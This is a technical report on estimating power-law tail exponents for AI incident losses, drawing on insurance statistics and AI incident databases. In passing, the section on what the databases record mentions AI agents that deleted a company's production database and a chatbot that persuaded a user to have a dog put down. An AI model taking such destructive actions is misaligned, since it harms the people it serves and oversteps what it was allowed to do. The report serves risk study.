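# Does Uncertainty About a Power-Law Tail Exponent Raise Estimates of Catastrophic Harm from AI Incidents?

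## Power-law losses and why the exponent matters

A power law describes how events become rarer as they become larger, with the frequency falling by a constant factor each time the size goes up tenfold. Researchers have fitted power laws to earthquakes, city populations and deaths in war. The tail exponent determines both how fast the frequency falls and how large the average loss is. This matters for estimating the expected harm from accidents and misuse involving artificial intelligence (AI), because an exponent estimated from a handful of events may be badly wrong. Averaging over plausible exponents usually gives a larger expected loss than using the single best estimate, but it is not obvious whether the larger figure is a correction or an exaggeration.

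Some terms first. The severity of an incident is the size of the harm it does, in deaths, money or some other countable unit. Take a class of incidents and keep only those that cost more than $1 million. That $1 million is the threshold, written x_m, above which the analyst assumes that the power law holds. Now suppose that one in 32 of these incidents costs more than $10 million. Under a power law, one in 32 of those costs more than $100 million, which makes about one in 1,000 of the original group, and one in 32 of those costs more than $1 billion. In symbols, the chance that a loss X exceeds some size x is

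P(X > x) = (x/x_m)^(-α)

where α is the tail exponent. The example has α = 1.5, since 10 to the power 1.5 is about 32. With α = 2 only one incident in 100 would pass $10 million, and with α = 1 it would be one in ten. The smaller the exponent, the more common the extreme losses. The quantity on the left is the exceedance probability.

Two conventions for the exponent are in use, and confusing them gives wrong results. Mark Newman's review, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail exponent called α here. Newman's 1.80 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980 is therefore a tail exponent of 0.80, and the 2.30 for the populations of US cities is 1.30. Newman also warns that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, that choosing the threshold takes judgement, and that some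 well-known examples remain unconfirmed. The sizes of forest fires, for instance, span six orders of magnitude, but the frequency of the largest fires may fall faster than a power law predicts.

### From the exponent to the average loss

For any α above 1, the average loss among incidents over the threshold is

mean = x_m × α/(α − 1)

The exponent α determines how much the largest losses add to the average. If losses are grouped into tenfold bands ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on), each band holds losses ten times as large as the band below it but only 10^(-α) times as many, so it contributes 10^(1-α) times as much to the average. At α = 2, each band adds a tenth of what the previous one added, and the sum converges quickly. At α = 1.5, each band adds 32% of the previous one. At α = 1.1, it adds 79%, so bands far beyond anything in the data still matter.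 At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and because the bands never end, the average is infinite.

| Tail exponent α | Mean loss, as a multiple of x_m | Chance that a loss exceeds 100 × x_m | Share of the mean from losses above 100 × x_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 in 251 | 40% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 158 | 63% |
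| 1 | infinite | 1 in 100 | undefined |

Any actual list of losses has a finite average, even if the power law that produced it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that if we average many separate samples from such a distribution, most of the averages will be modest but occasionally one will be enormous, and the largest grows as we take more samples. The average never settles on a fixed value, so the figure from one sample is a poor guide to the next. In Newman's data, wars and solar flares both have exponents in the range where the mean is infinite. Real harms do have a ceiling, if only the size of the world's population. This makes the mean finite, but its value depends heavily on where the ceiling is.

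The second column also shows why errors in α do not cancel out. Raising α from 1.5 to 2 lowers the mean from 3 times the threshold to 2 times, while lowering α to 1 makes the mean infinite. Smaller changes are also asymmetric, with a mean of 2.25 times the threshold at 1.8 and 6 times at 1.2. An analyst who thinks 1.2 and 1.8 equally likely should therefore expect a mean of 4.125 times the threshold, even though the average exponent is still 1.5. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (Taleb, 2016) shows more generally that spreading out the possible exponents raises the expected mean, provided they all stay above 1 and their average does not change, because the mean is a convex function of α. If the analyst's single best estimate of α is not the average of the plausible exponents, accounting for uncertainty may not give a higher mean than that estimate does.

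### One exponent or many

Bayesian statistics handles an unknown exponent by assigning probabilities to its possible values, called the prior before the data come in and the posterior after. Suppose the prior gives a probability of one half each to 1.2 and 1.8, and the first recorded loss is $2 million, twice the threshold. A loss of that size is almost equally likely under either exponent, so the posterior probability of 1.2 rises only to 50.3%. A first loss of $100 million would be more than ten times as likely under 1.2 as under 1.8, and would have raised the probability of 1.2 to 91%. Most losses are ordinary ones that do little to separate the two exponents, which is the basic reason small samples leave so much doubt about α.

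There are two ways to turn the posterior into an expected loss. A plug-in estimate puts a single value of α into the formula for the mean. Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that this is considerably better than averaging the recorded losses, because α extrapolates to large losses missing from the record. But it ignores the uncertainty about α. The alternative is to take the mean of the predictive distribution, which averages the probability of each loss size over all possible exponents, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, calls this approach more appropriate and complains that most estimates in economics skip it.

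With the posterior at half and half, the two methods compare as follows.

| Loss greater than | Plug-in, α = 1.5 | Predictive, α = 1.2 or 1.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 35% | 36% | 1.02 |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 473 | 2.1 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 126,000 | 8 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 32 million | 32 |

The two methods give nearly the same results near the threshold, where the data are. They diverge for much larger losses, because nearly all of the predictive probability there comes from the lower exponent. Taleb's claim that the lowest possible exponent dominates the far tail regardless of its probability is correct in the limit. For actual loss sizes, the probability matters because it determines how large losses must be before that exponent dominates. If the analyst gave an exponent of 1.2 only a 1% chance, it would contribute more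 than an exponent of 1.8 only to the odds of losses beyond about 2,100 times the threshold, or $2.1 billion here. That 1% chance would matter to an analyst concerned with losses of $100 billion but not to one concerned with losses of $50 million.

### Higher than what?

To call a figure inflated is to compare it with something, and in this subject people have at least three different comparisons in mind.

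The simplest comparison is with the plug-in estimate. In the two-exponent example, the adjusted mean is 4.125 times the threshold and the plug-in mean is 3 times the threshold, so including the uncertainty raises the estimate by a factor of 1.375. The ratio of the two means, called the inflation factor, does not by itself show which method is closer to the truth.

Comparing these figures with the true mean is harder because nobody knows it. If the real exponent is 1.8, the adjusted figure is 83% too high and the plug-in figure is 33% too high. If it is 1.2, the adjusted figure is 31% too low and the plug-in figure is 50% too low. The adjusted figure can therefore easily overshoot in a particular case, but its errors balance out over many such cases if the probabilities assigned to the exponents are sound. In discussing historical violence, Taleb makes a further claim, that uncertainty about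 α is more likely to make the true mean higher than lower. Convexity does not establish this. In the example, the true mean is equally likely to be above or below the plug-in figure, but it is further away when it is above.

The third comparison is with the average of the losses on record, which is what most people would reach for first. Here a large gap is normal. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, works out how much of the true mean comes from losses bigger than the biggest one in the sample. For a sample of n losses the expected share is approximately

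Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial, and here is always between 0.88 and 1. With 20 losses and α = 1.5 the share is about a third. With α = 1.1 it is nearly three quarters. The sample average is still unbiased, in the sense that it comes out right over many repetitions, but it does so by being somewhat too low most of the time and far too high occasionally. In Taleb's simulation with α = 1.25 and 1,000 losses, the sample average fell below the true mean about 80% of the time.

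Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, fitted a tail to war deaths and compared the mean it implied with the plain average of recorded conflicts. At the lower thresholds, the fitted mean was almost three times the plain average. The fitted mean is itself an estimate, so the ratio does not measure error against a known true value. But it shows that an adjusted figure can be well above the historical average without being exaggerated. An analyst who rejects an estimate only because it is several times the average of past losses misunderstands how heavy-tailed samples behave.

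### Why the question arises for AI

Few recorded harms from AI are large. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) counts 1,498 incidents in one tracker, of which only ten have the top severity rating for direct financial harm. The harms that worry people most are much larger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, which defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of such an outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if current practices continue. Those estimates cover everything a kind of risk might do over five years, so they are not probabilities for a single incident. California's law on large AI developers, SB 53 (2025), has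 a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

Nobody has established that AI losses follow a power law. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a mechanism that could produce one, in which a system drifts past a critical point and jumps to a much more harmful state, but this is a toy model without loss data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says only that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Data are also scarce for catastrophic cyberattacks, which are probably the closest comparison. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) describes a dataset of six large events in a decade as too small to test any distribution.

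*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. A fitted power law partly avoids this mistake because it gives some probability to losses of any size. But its exponent is still estimated from past events. If an AI-assisted pandemic has causes unlike those of a chatbot misquoting a refund policy, an exponent estimated from incidents like the chatbot's may be of little use for estimating the risk of such a pandemic.

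Even if a single power law covered all losses, extrapolating far above the threshold would magnify any error in α. With the threshold still at $1 million, a loss above $1 billion is a 1-in-32,000 event at α = 1.5 and a 1-in-4,000 event at α = 1.2, a factor of eight. For a loss above $100 billion, the odds are 1 in 32 million at α = 1.5 and 1 in a million at α = 1.2, a factor of 32. An analyst would have to know α to within about 0.06 to estimate that last probability to within a factor of two.

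## Estimating the exponent from a few large losses

Suppose an analyst has a record of 20 losses, all above the $1 million threshold, and wants to estimate α. Only one number from the record matters. Divide each loss by x_m, take the natural logarithm and add up the results. Call that sum T, and suppose that in this twenty-loss example it comes to 13.33. The estimated tail exponent is then

α̂ = n/T = 20/13.33 = 1.5

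where n is the number of losses and the hat marks an estimate.

The formula comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that would have made the recorded losses most probable. Under a power law, the probability density of a loss of size x is α x_m^α / x^(α+1). Multiplying the densities of all n losses and taking the logarithm gives

n ln α − αT

plus a term that does not contain α. The slope of this expression is n/α − T, which is positive for small α, negative for large α and zero at α = n/T. The result also has a simple interpretation. As Li, Sun and Peng (2019), in *Fisher–Rao Geometry and Jeffreys Prior for Pareto Distribution*, observe, ln(X/x_m) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The average logarithm in the example is 0.67, and its reciprocal is 1.5.

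Taking logarithms also limits the influence of any single loss. In *Estimation in the Pareto Distribution*, Rytgaard prices reinsurance for a motor portfolio with 16 losses above 1.5 million, the largest being 19.18 million. Averaging the recorded losses gives an annual premium of 4.98 million, while estimating the exponent first gives 3.65 million. If the largest loss had been 9.18 million, both premiums would have been about 2.98 million, a drop of 40% for the first method and 18% for the second.

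Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) point out in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that n/T is equivalent to the Hill estimator, the standard tool for heavy tails in finance and insurance. Hill's version takes the largest losses from a longer list, measures them relative to the largest loss left out, and gives 1/α, usually written ξ. The paper follows Newman's convention for the exponent, so this report subtracts one from its exponents.

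Fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes is a common but bad alternative to maximum likelihood. Clauset and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 values drawn from a power law with α = 1.5. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50, while the straight line gave 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins that widen at larger values. Either straight-line estimate would imply an infinite mean, when the true mean is 3 times the threshold. The error bars on these estimates were small, so an analyst could not have detected the problem from them.

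Death counts are whole numbers, so the formula needs a slight change. Replacing x_m with x_m − ½ inside the logarithms is accurate to about 1% when the threshold is six or more. Some records give losses only in ranges. Virkar and Clauset (2012) adapt the method to such records but warn that grouping makes it even harder to assess the tail.

### How far off the estimate can be

The usual standard error is α̂/√n, which is 0.34 in the twenty-loss example. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 0.84 to 2.16. This interval assumes symmetric errors, which they are not in small samples. An exact interval is just as easy to calculate.

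Each α ln(X/x_m) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Doubling it gives a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom, and adding up n independent ones gives a chi-squared variable with 2n. So

2αT follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom

whatever the value of α. With 20 losses there are 40 degrees of freedom, and such a variable falls between 24.43 and 59.34 in 95% of samples. Dividing both limits by 2T, or 26.66, gives an interval for α of 0.92 to 2.23.

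This range of α implies a very wide range of expected losses. The plug-in mean is 3 times the threshold, or $3 million. At α = 2.23 the mean would be 1.8 times the threshold, and at any α of 1 or less it would be infinite. An 80% interval, which many people would consider too lenient, runs from 1.09 to 1.94, with corresponding means from 12 down to 2.1 times the threshold. Deciding how much probability to give to values of α at or below 1 requires a prior.

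The estimate is also biased upward. Its average over many samples is nα/(n − 1), so it tends to make the tail look thinner than it is.

| Number of losses | Average estimate if the true α is 1.5 | 95% interval if the estimate is 1.5 | Mean loss across that interval, as a multiple of x_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.49 to 3.07 | 1.5 to infinite |
| 20 | 1.58 | 0.92 to 2.23 | 1.8 to infinite |
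| 100 | 1.52 | 1.22 to 1.81 | 2.2 to 5.5 |

The bias in the estimated α is 25% of α with five losses, 5% with 20 and 1% with 100. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least about 50 observations, where the average error is around 1%. That figure covers only the bias, and individual estimates from 50 losses still scatter by about 14%, according to Rytgaard. Rytgaard also notes that reinsurers often have only five or ten losses. If the estimate stayed at 1.5, the 95% interval would need 29 losses to exclude an infinite mean.

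The estimator (n − 1)/T removes the bias from α. In the example it gives 1.43, which raises the plug-in mean from 3 to 3.35 times the threshold. Rytgaard argues that plugging in the unbiased exponent overestimates the mean, because the mean is a convex function of α. Rytgaard derives a different formula that is right on average for any fixed α above 1, and here it gives 2.66 times the threshold. This correction lowers the estimate, whereas Bayesian averaging over possible exponents usually raises it. The methods differ in what they average over: Rytgaard's uses the samples that one exponent could produce, and the Bayesian method uses the exponents that could have produced one sample. The gap between 2.66 and 3.35 is small compared with the width of the interval.

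These results also require the losses to be independent. If one faulty model causes 10 of the 20 losses, the analyst has much less information than 20 independent losses would provide. A traditional remedy is to keep only the largest loss from each cluster of related losses, which shrinks the sample further.

### Choosing the threshold

Rytgaard stresses that the exact results so far depend on knowing x_m. A reinsurer may receive a list of the largest losses without knowing whether it includes every loss above 100,000, 120,000 or 150,000. The maximum-likelihood estimate of x_m is then the smallest loss on the list. This makes one of the logarithms zero, which removes two degrees of freedom and raises the average estimate of α to nα/(n − 2), or 11% too high with 20 losses.

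More often the analyst has losses of all sizes and must decide where the power law begins. Raising the threshold from $1 million to $2 million in the twenty-loss example would leave about seven losses if α is 1.5. An estimate of 1.5 from seven losses has a 95% interval of 0.60 to 2.80. Lowering the threshold to $500,000 would give about 57 losses and a much narrower interval if the power law holds that far down. If it does not, the estimate will be wrong despite the narrow interval.

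Clauset and colleagues measured both kinds of error by simulating 5,000 samples of 2,500 values from a distribution that follows a power law only above 100. The average estimate was accurate with the threshold at 100, and its error grew slowly as they raised the threshold and quickly as they lowered it. So setting the threshold somewhat too high distorts the estimate less than setting it too low, provided enough losses remain. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, suggest a minimum of about 20, so the twenty-loss example has barely enough.

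The paper by Clauset and colleagues also proposes an automatic rule for choosing the threshold. The rule tries each recorded loss as the threshold, fits α to the losses above it, and measures the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). It then selects the threshold with the smallest gap. In their tests, the rule worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the true threshold, though they had designed the test distribution to be difficult. However, *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) finds that the rule tends to set the threshold too high, which increases the error in the exponent. That is tolerable in a large dataset. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, for example, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) had more than 200,000 complaints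 to the French gendarmerie. They used a different automatic method and concluded that the mean cyber loss was finite. For an analyst with only 20 losses, discarding half of them would be a serious problem.

Stability plots are the older approach. If losses follow a power law above some point, raising the threshold further should leave α unchanged, so the analyst plots the estimate against the threshold and looks for where the curve flattens. Belzile and Davison call this "notoriously difficult". Neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so the curve wanders like a random walk and can look flat or sloped by chance. They tried one automated version on 139 years of summer rainfall in Padua, and it kept either 54 or 20 of the observations depending on how much of the data it searched. In a plot of the twenty-loss example, the estimate from the ten largest losses would have a standard error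 of 32%, so a real change in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.2 would not be visible.

An analyst can average over several thresholds instead of picking one. Jessup, Mailhot and Pigeon (2025), in *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging*, fit a separate model for each candidate threshold, weight each model by the probability that it is the true one and combine the results. They simulated 10,000 datasets in which the tail began at 700. Their method estimated the threshold at 697 on average, with a standard deviation of 17. But in about 96% of the datasets, the single model with the estimated threshold described the tail better than the averaged model did. Averaging therefore mainly protects against a bad choice of threshold. It also needs many losses on both sides of the candidate thresholds, which a list of 20 large losses does not provide.

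Belzile and Davison note that analysts often ignore uncertainty about the threshold once they have chosen one. The interval of 0.92 to 2.23 in the twenty-loss example leaves out that uncertainty.

### Letting the shape of the tail vary

The generalized Pareto distribution relaxes the assumption of an exact power law. For a loss that exceeds the threshold, it gives the chance that the excess is larger than y as

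P(X − x_m > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, when positive, equals 1/α. Setting σ = x_m/α recovers the power law. A ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail with a maximum possible loss. The formula has a theoretical justification too, since under mild conditions the excesses over a high enough threshold approach it whatever the original distribution was.

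This flexibility can prevent a serious error, because the Hill estimator always returns a positive ξ when the losses exceed the threshold and so cannot detect a tail thinner than a power law. On the Padua rainfall data, Belzile and Davison found that the Hill estimator gave a much heavier tail than the generalized Pareto fit. As they included more observations, the Hill estimate of the rainfall to expect once a century kept rising, while the generalized Pareto estimate barely changed.

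The generalized Pareto gives a less precise estimate of ξ than the Hill estimator. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is ξ/√n for the Hill estimator and (1 + ξ)/√n for the generalized Pareto. At α = 1.5 the generalized Pareto's error is 2.5 times as large, so an analyst using it would need 125 losses to match the precision that the Hill estimator gets from 20. In the twenty-loss example, the generalized Pareto's 95% interval for ξ is about −0.06 to 1.40, which runs from a tail with a fixed maximum to a power law with α = 0.71.

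Even that interval is optimistic. *Quasi-conjugate Bayes estimates for GPD parameters and application to heavy tails modelling* (Diebolt, Garrido and colleagues, 2011) reports that the large-sample theory holds only above about 500 exceedances and recommends Bayesian intervals for smaller samples. With 20 losses, the power law gives a usable interval for α largely because it assumes the shape of the tail in advance.

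### Power law, lognormal or stretched exponential

Two other distributions often fit large losses about as well as a power law does. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. In a stretched exponential, the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to exp(−λx^β), where β is less than 1. Both can resemble a power law over a wide range, but their tails eventually become thinner than any power law's. Their means are also always finite.

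Clauset and colleagues use two tests to tell the families apart. The goodness-of-fit test checks whether a power law is plausible. The analyst fits a power law, records the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the fit and the data, then simulates thousands of datasets from the fitted law and refits each one to get its own gap. The p-value is the share of simulated gaps larger than the real one, and a value of 0.1 or less rules out the power law. The likelihood-ratio test compares the power law with a rival by summing the differences in log probability density across all the losses. A total far from zero, relative to its expected scatter, favours one family over the other.

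Neither test has much power in small samples. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 or fewer observations from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, the goodness-of-fit test on average accepted all three as power laws. They also applied both tests to 24 real datasets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, but the lognormal remained possible in every dataset except one, the sizes of web downloads. For the 70 wars above the fitted threshold, the likelihood ratio slightly favoured both the lognormal and the stretched exponential over the power law, but the differences were well within the range of chance. With 59 electrical blackouts, the likelihood ratio test could not confidently exclude even a plain exponential, which has a far thinner tail than a power law.

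An example shows why 20 losses provide so little information. If all losses followed a lognormal distribution with a median of about $8,500 and a standard deviation of 2 on the logarithmic scale, fewer than 1% would exceed $1 million. An analyst who fitted a power law to a large sample of these larger losses would get α = 1.5, the same as in the twenty-loss example.

| Loss greater than | Power law, α = 1.5 | Lognormal | Ratio |
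|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 35% | 37% | 0.96 |
| $10 million | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.3 |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,200 | 6 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 103 |

The largest of 20 losses from this power law will typically be about $9.5 million, so nearly all the data lie where the two curves almost coincide. On average, 0.63 of the 20 losses would exceed $10 million under the power law, compared with 0.48 under the lognormal. If the power law is true, the likelihood-ratio total for 20 losses will average about 0.1 in its favour but vary by about 0.5 by chance. The analyst would need roughly 1,500 losses for an even chance of a significant result at the 10% level. Lognormals with a larger spread than this one bend even less and are harder to distinguish from a power law.

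Replacing the power law with a lognormal changes the average loss here only modestly, from $3 million to $2.6 million, but it changes the chance of a loss above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. By comparison, changing α from 1.5 to 1.2 changes that chance by a factor of eight. An interval for α does not include the uncertainty about which distribution is correct, because it assumes a power law.

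An analyst can account for both kinds of uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the families as well as to the exponents. The effect depends on which family the analyst starts with. If it is the power law, giving the lognormal a probability of one half cuts the chance of a loss above $1 billion from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 63,000. The percentage reduction can never exceed the probability given to the lognormal. If the analyst starts with the lognormal, giving the power law a 10% probability raises the chance of such a loss elevenfold. In both cases, almost all of the resulting chance comes from the power law.

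Uncertainty about the family of distributions therefore tends to lower an estimate based on a power law, while uncertainty about α tends to raise it. Clauset and colleagues give some reason to take the downward adjustment seriously. In almost half of their 24 datasets, including earthquakes, forest fires and solar flares, a power law with an exponential cut-off at large sizes fitted clearly better than a pure one. Most of those datasets had hundreds or thousands of observations above the threshold. When the data are not enough to distinguish between families, they advise looking for a theoretical reason to prefer one, but there is little theory about AI losses so far.

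## What AI incident records can measure, and how their gaps move the exponent

The twenty-loss example assumes the analyst has a list of losses in dollars. Public databases of AI incidents contain thousands of entries but seldom give the dollar loss for each. Which incidents they include also depends on what journalists noticed and companies disclosed. Both problems affect the estimate of α.

### What the databases record

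The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news reports, grouped under numbered incidents. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before adding it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents added between February and April 2026. The largest group is 22 scams that used faked videos or voices. Seven incidents involve physical systems such as robotaxis and delivery robots, and another seven involve software agents that took actions such as deleting a company's production database. Many of the 109 incidents date from 2024 or earlier. Atherton counts another 148 added from May to July, which brought the numbering to 1618, and a later page of the database includes incident 1783.

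The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a large language model to classify the incidents in these same reports by cause, type of risk and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. The export of 10 June 2026 that Giudici and colleagues analysed had 1,498, including 567 under malicious actors, 314 under system failures and 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harm.

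The OECD's monitor is much larger, with more than 17,000 entries in September 2026. Software compiles it from news articles, and it counts hazards as well as incidents. The fourth source, AIAAIC, is a manually reviewed repository of AI incidents and controversies. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database and found 499 incidents involving generative AI. They left out the OECD monitor because of its automatic curation and broader definition of an incident. Adding these totals together would be a mistake because the same event can appear in several databases.

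### Why severity ratings do not give an exponent

The MIT tracker rates each incident on ten types of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm. Each type gets separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The ratings run from 0 to 5, where 1 means negligible and 5 means catastrophic. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues report 1,166 incidents rated 1 and ten rated 5.

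These ratings are ordinal. They rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much larger one loss is than another. The formula for α uses the ratio of each loss to the threshold, so the ratings alone can't determine α. About one incident in 150 reaches the top rating of 5. If that rating begins at a loss 1,000 times as large as the loss where a rating of 1 begins, a power law fitted to those two points would have an α of about 0.7 and an infinite mean. If the ratio were only 10, α would be a little above 2 and the mean would be just under twice the threshold.

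The tracker's scale has quantifiable criteria for its levels. If the criteria for one type of harm are amounts of money or numbers of deaths, the ratings are losses grouped into ranges, and Virkar and Clauset's method for grouped data could apply. But the highest level, 5, has no upper limit, so it includes both a loss just above its threshold and one a hundred times larger. Ratings for different types of harm also cannot be pooled. Mylius (2025), who describes how the tool works in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, does not claim that a given level means the same thing for privacy as for physical injury.

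The ratings also contain errors. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated ten incidents independently. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but this is a low standard because the experts' initial agreement was weak.

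These errors affect the exponent less than the missing ratios do. If four of the ten incidents with the top financial rating belonged one level down, α would rise by about 0.07 under the 1,000-fold assumption. Changing that assumption to tenfold raises α by about 1.4.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns numerical weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 to four severity levels for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. Of these incidents, 33 were negligible, 39 were minor, three were substantial and none were severe. The monthly number of incidents showed no trend (p = 0.775), while the severity-weighted total showed a weak upward trend (p = 0.078).

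None of the 75 incidents was rated severe, which is odd because they include fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018. Abraham and colleagues point out that the field they used rates impact on national security, which is a poor measure of physical harm. One of the three incidents rated substantial was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The weights cannot be used to estimate an exponent either. Treating them as real sizes would give an α of about 0.5 between the first two levels and 2.2 between the second and third, and different weights would give different values.

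### Fields that could give an exponent

To estimate α, an analyst needs a countable quantity for each incident, such as deaths, money lost or people affected. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data on tangible harms are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible ones.

Deaths are the easiest of the three to define. But most AI incidents kill nobody, and the simple correction for whole numbers works well only with a threshold of about six deaths or more, which would exclude nearly all the fatal incidents in these databases. Financial losses cover more incidents, but the amount depends on whose losses count. A failed chatbot may cost its operator a small refund and a large legal bill, and cost the customer a different amount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists estimated losses among the fields insurers would need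 in a shared database, along with the type of harm, the underlying model, the dates and the parties affected.

The MIT export has fields for the number of people, and one of the tracker's charts separates incidents affecting more than 1,000 people from those affecting more than a million. These levels differ by a known factor of 1,000. If one in 32 of the incidents that harmed more than 1,000 people harmed more than a million, α would be 0.5. That exponent would describe how many people an incident reaches, not how much harm it does. A privacy leak that reaches a million users may do less damage than a crash that kills ten. The chart also includes people who were exposed to a risk without being harmed.

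Some records describe harm that may never have happened. When a report did not say whether anyone was actually harmed, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues coded the worst case. For example, they assumed that a user whom a chatbot persuaded to have a dog put down had made the wrong decision. This rule is reasonable in a study of the kinds of harm AI can do, but applying it to dollar losses would make the tail look heavier than it is. An older scale in the AI Incident Database has a similar problem, because its "critical" level covers both incidents that killed many people and incidents that almost did.

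There appears to be no published tail exponent for AI incident losses. The nearest work is on cyber losses. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* resamples a set of smaller cyber events 10,000 times, fits a power law to each resample, and extrapolates to losses up to 1,000 times as large as the MOVEit breach, the largest event in the data. An analyst with dollar losses for enough AI incidents could use the same procedure, but would need a reason to think the two kinds of loss have similar tails before reusing the cyber exponent.

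### How much each gap matters

Suppose someone has found the dollar amounts for the 20 losses in the running example. What would change if the record were more complete?

Adding a loss raises n by one and raises T by the logarithm of the ratio of the loss to the threshold. The average logarithm in the example, 0.67, corresponds to a loss of about $1.95 million. Including a missing loss smaller than that raises α and makes the tail look thinner, while including a larger one lowers α. The table shows the results of several corrections, each made separately to the original 20 losses.

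| Correction to the record | Estimated α | Mean loss, as a multiple of x_m | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Add ten losses of $1.1 million | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1 in 2 million |
| Add one loss of $1 billion | 1.04 | 28 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Add three losses of $10 million | 1.14 | 8.3 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Remove a disputed loss of $9.5 million | 1.71 | 2.4 | 1 in 140,000 |
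| Merge five linked losses of $1.5 million | 1.2 | 6 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fit two groups of ten separately | 2 and 1.2 | 4 | 1 in 7,900 |

### Unreported small losses

News reports favour dramatic incidents. Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where this effect can be measured, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents. The monthly counts were almost uncorrelated (0.12). When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database increased because of the press coverage.

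If the 20 losses omit ten small ones of $1.1 million each, including them lowers the mean by 36%, from $3 million to about $1.9 million. The expected total falls only from $60 million to about $57 million, because there are now 30 losses. The expected number of losses above $1 billion falls much more, by a factor of about 42. This gap therefore affects an estimate of total harm less than an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, provided the number of losses and their average size come from the same record.

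Real underreporting would decline gradually with loss size rather than stop at $1.1 million. Suppose a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded. Recorded losses then still follow a power law, but with an exponent 0.3 lower than the true one, since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. A recorded α of 1.5 would mean a true α of 1.8 and a mean of 2.25 times the threshold. If every loss above some size gets reported, the recorded tail above that size has the correct exponent.

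Larger losses could just as possibly be less likely to be recorded. If a loss ten times as large is half as likely to enter the record, a recorded α of 1.5 means a true α of 1.2 and a mean of 6 times the threshold. In both cases the recorded losses fit a power law perfectly, so no goodness-of-fit test could detect the distortion. The analyst would need to compare the record with a more complete source, like the California collision reports.

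### Concealed and missing large losses

Some large losses are probably concealed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that many disputes are settled out of court, that lawsuits often take months or years to resolve, and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose failures. Three concealed losses of $10 million each would lower α to 1.14 and almost triple the mean.

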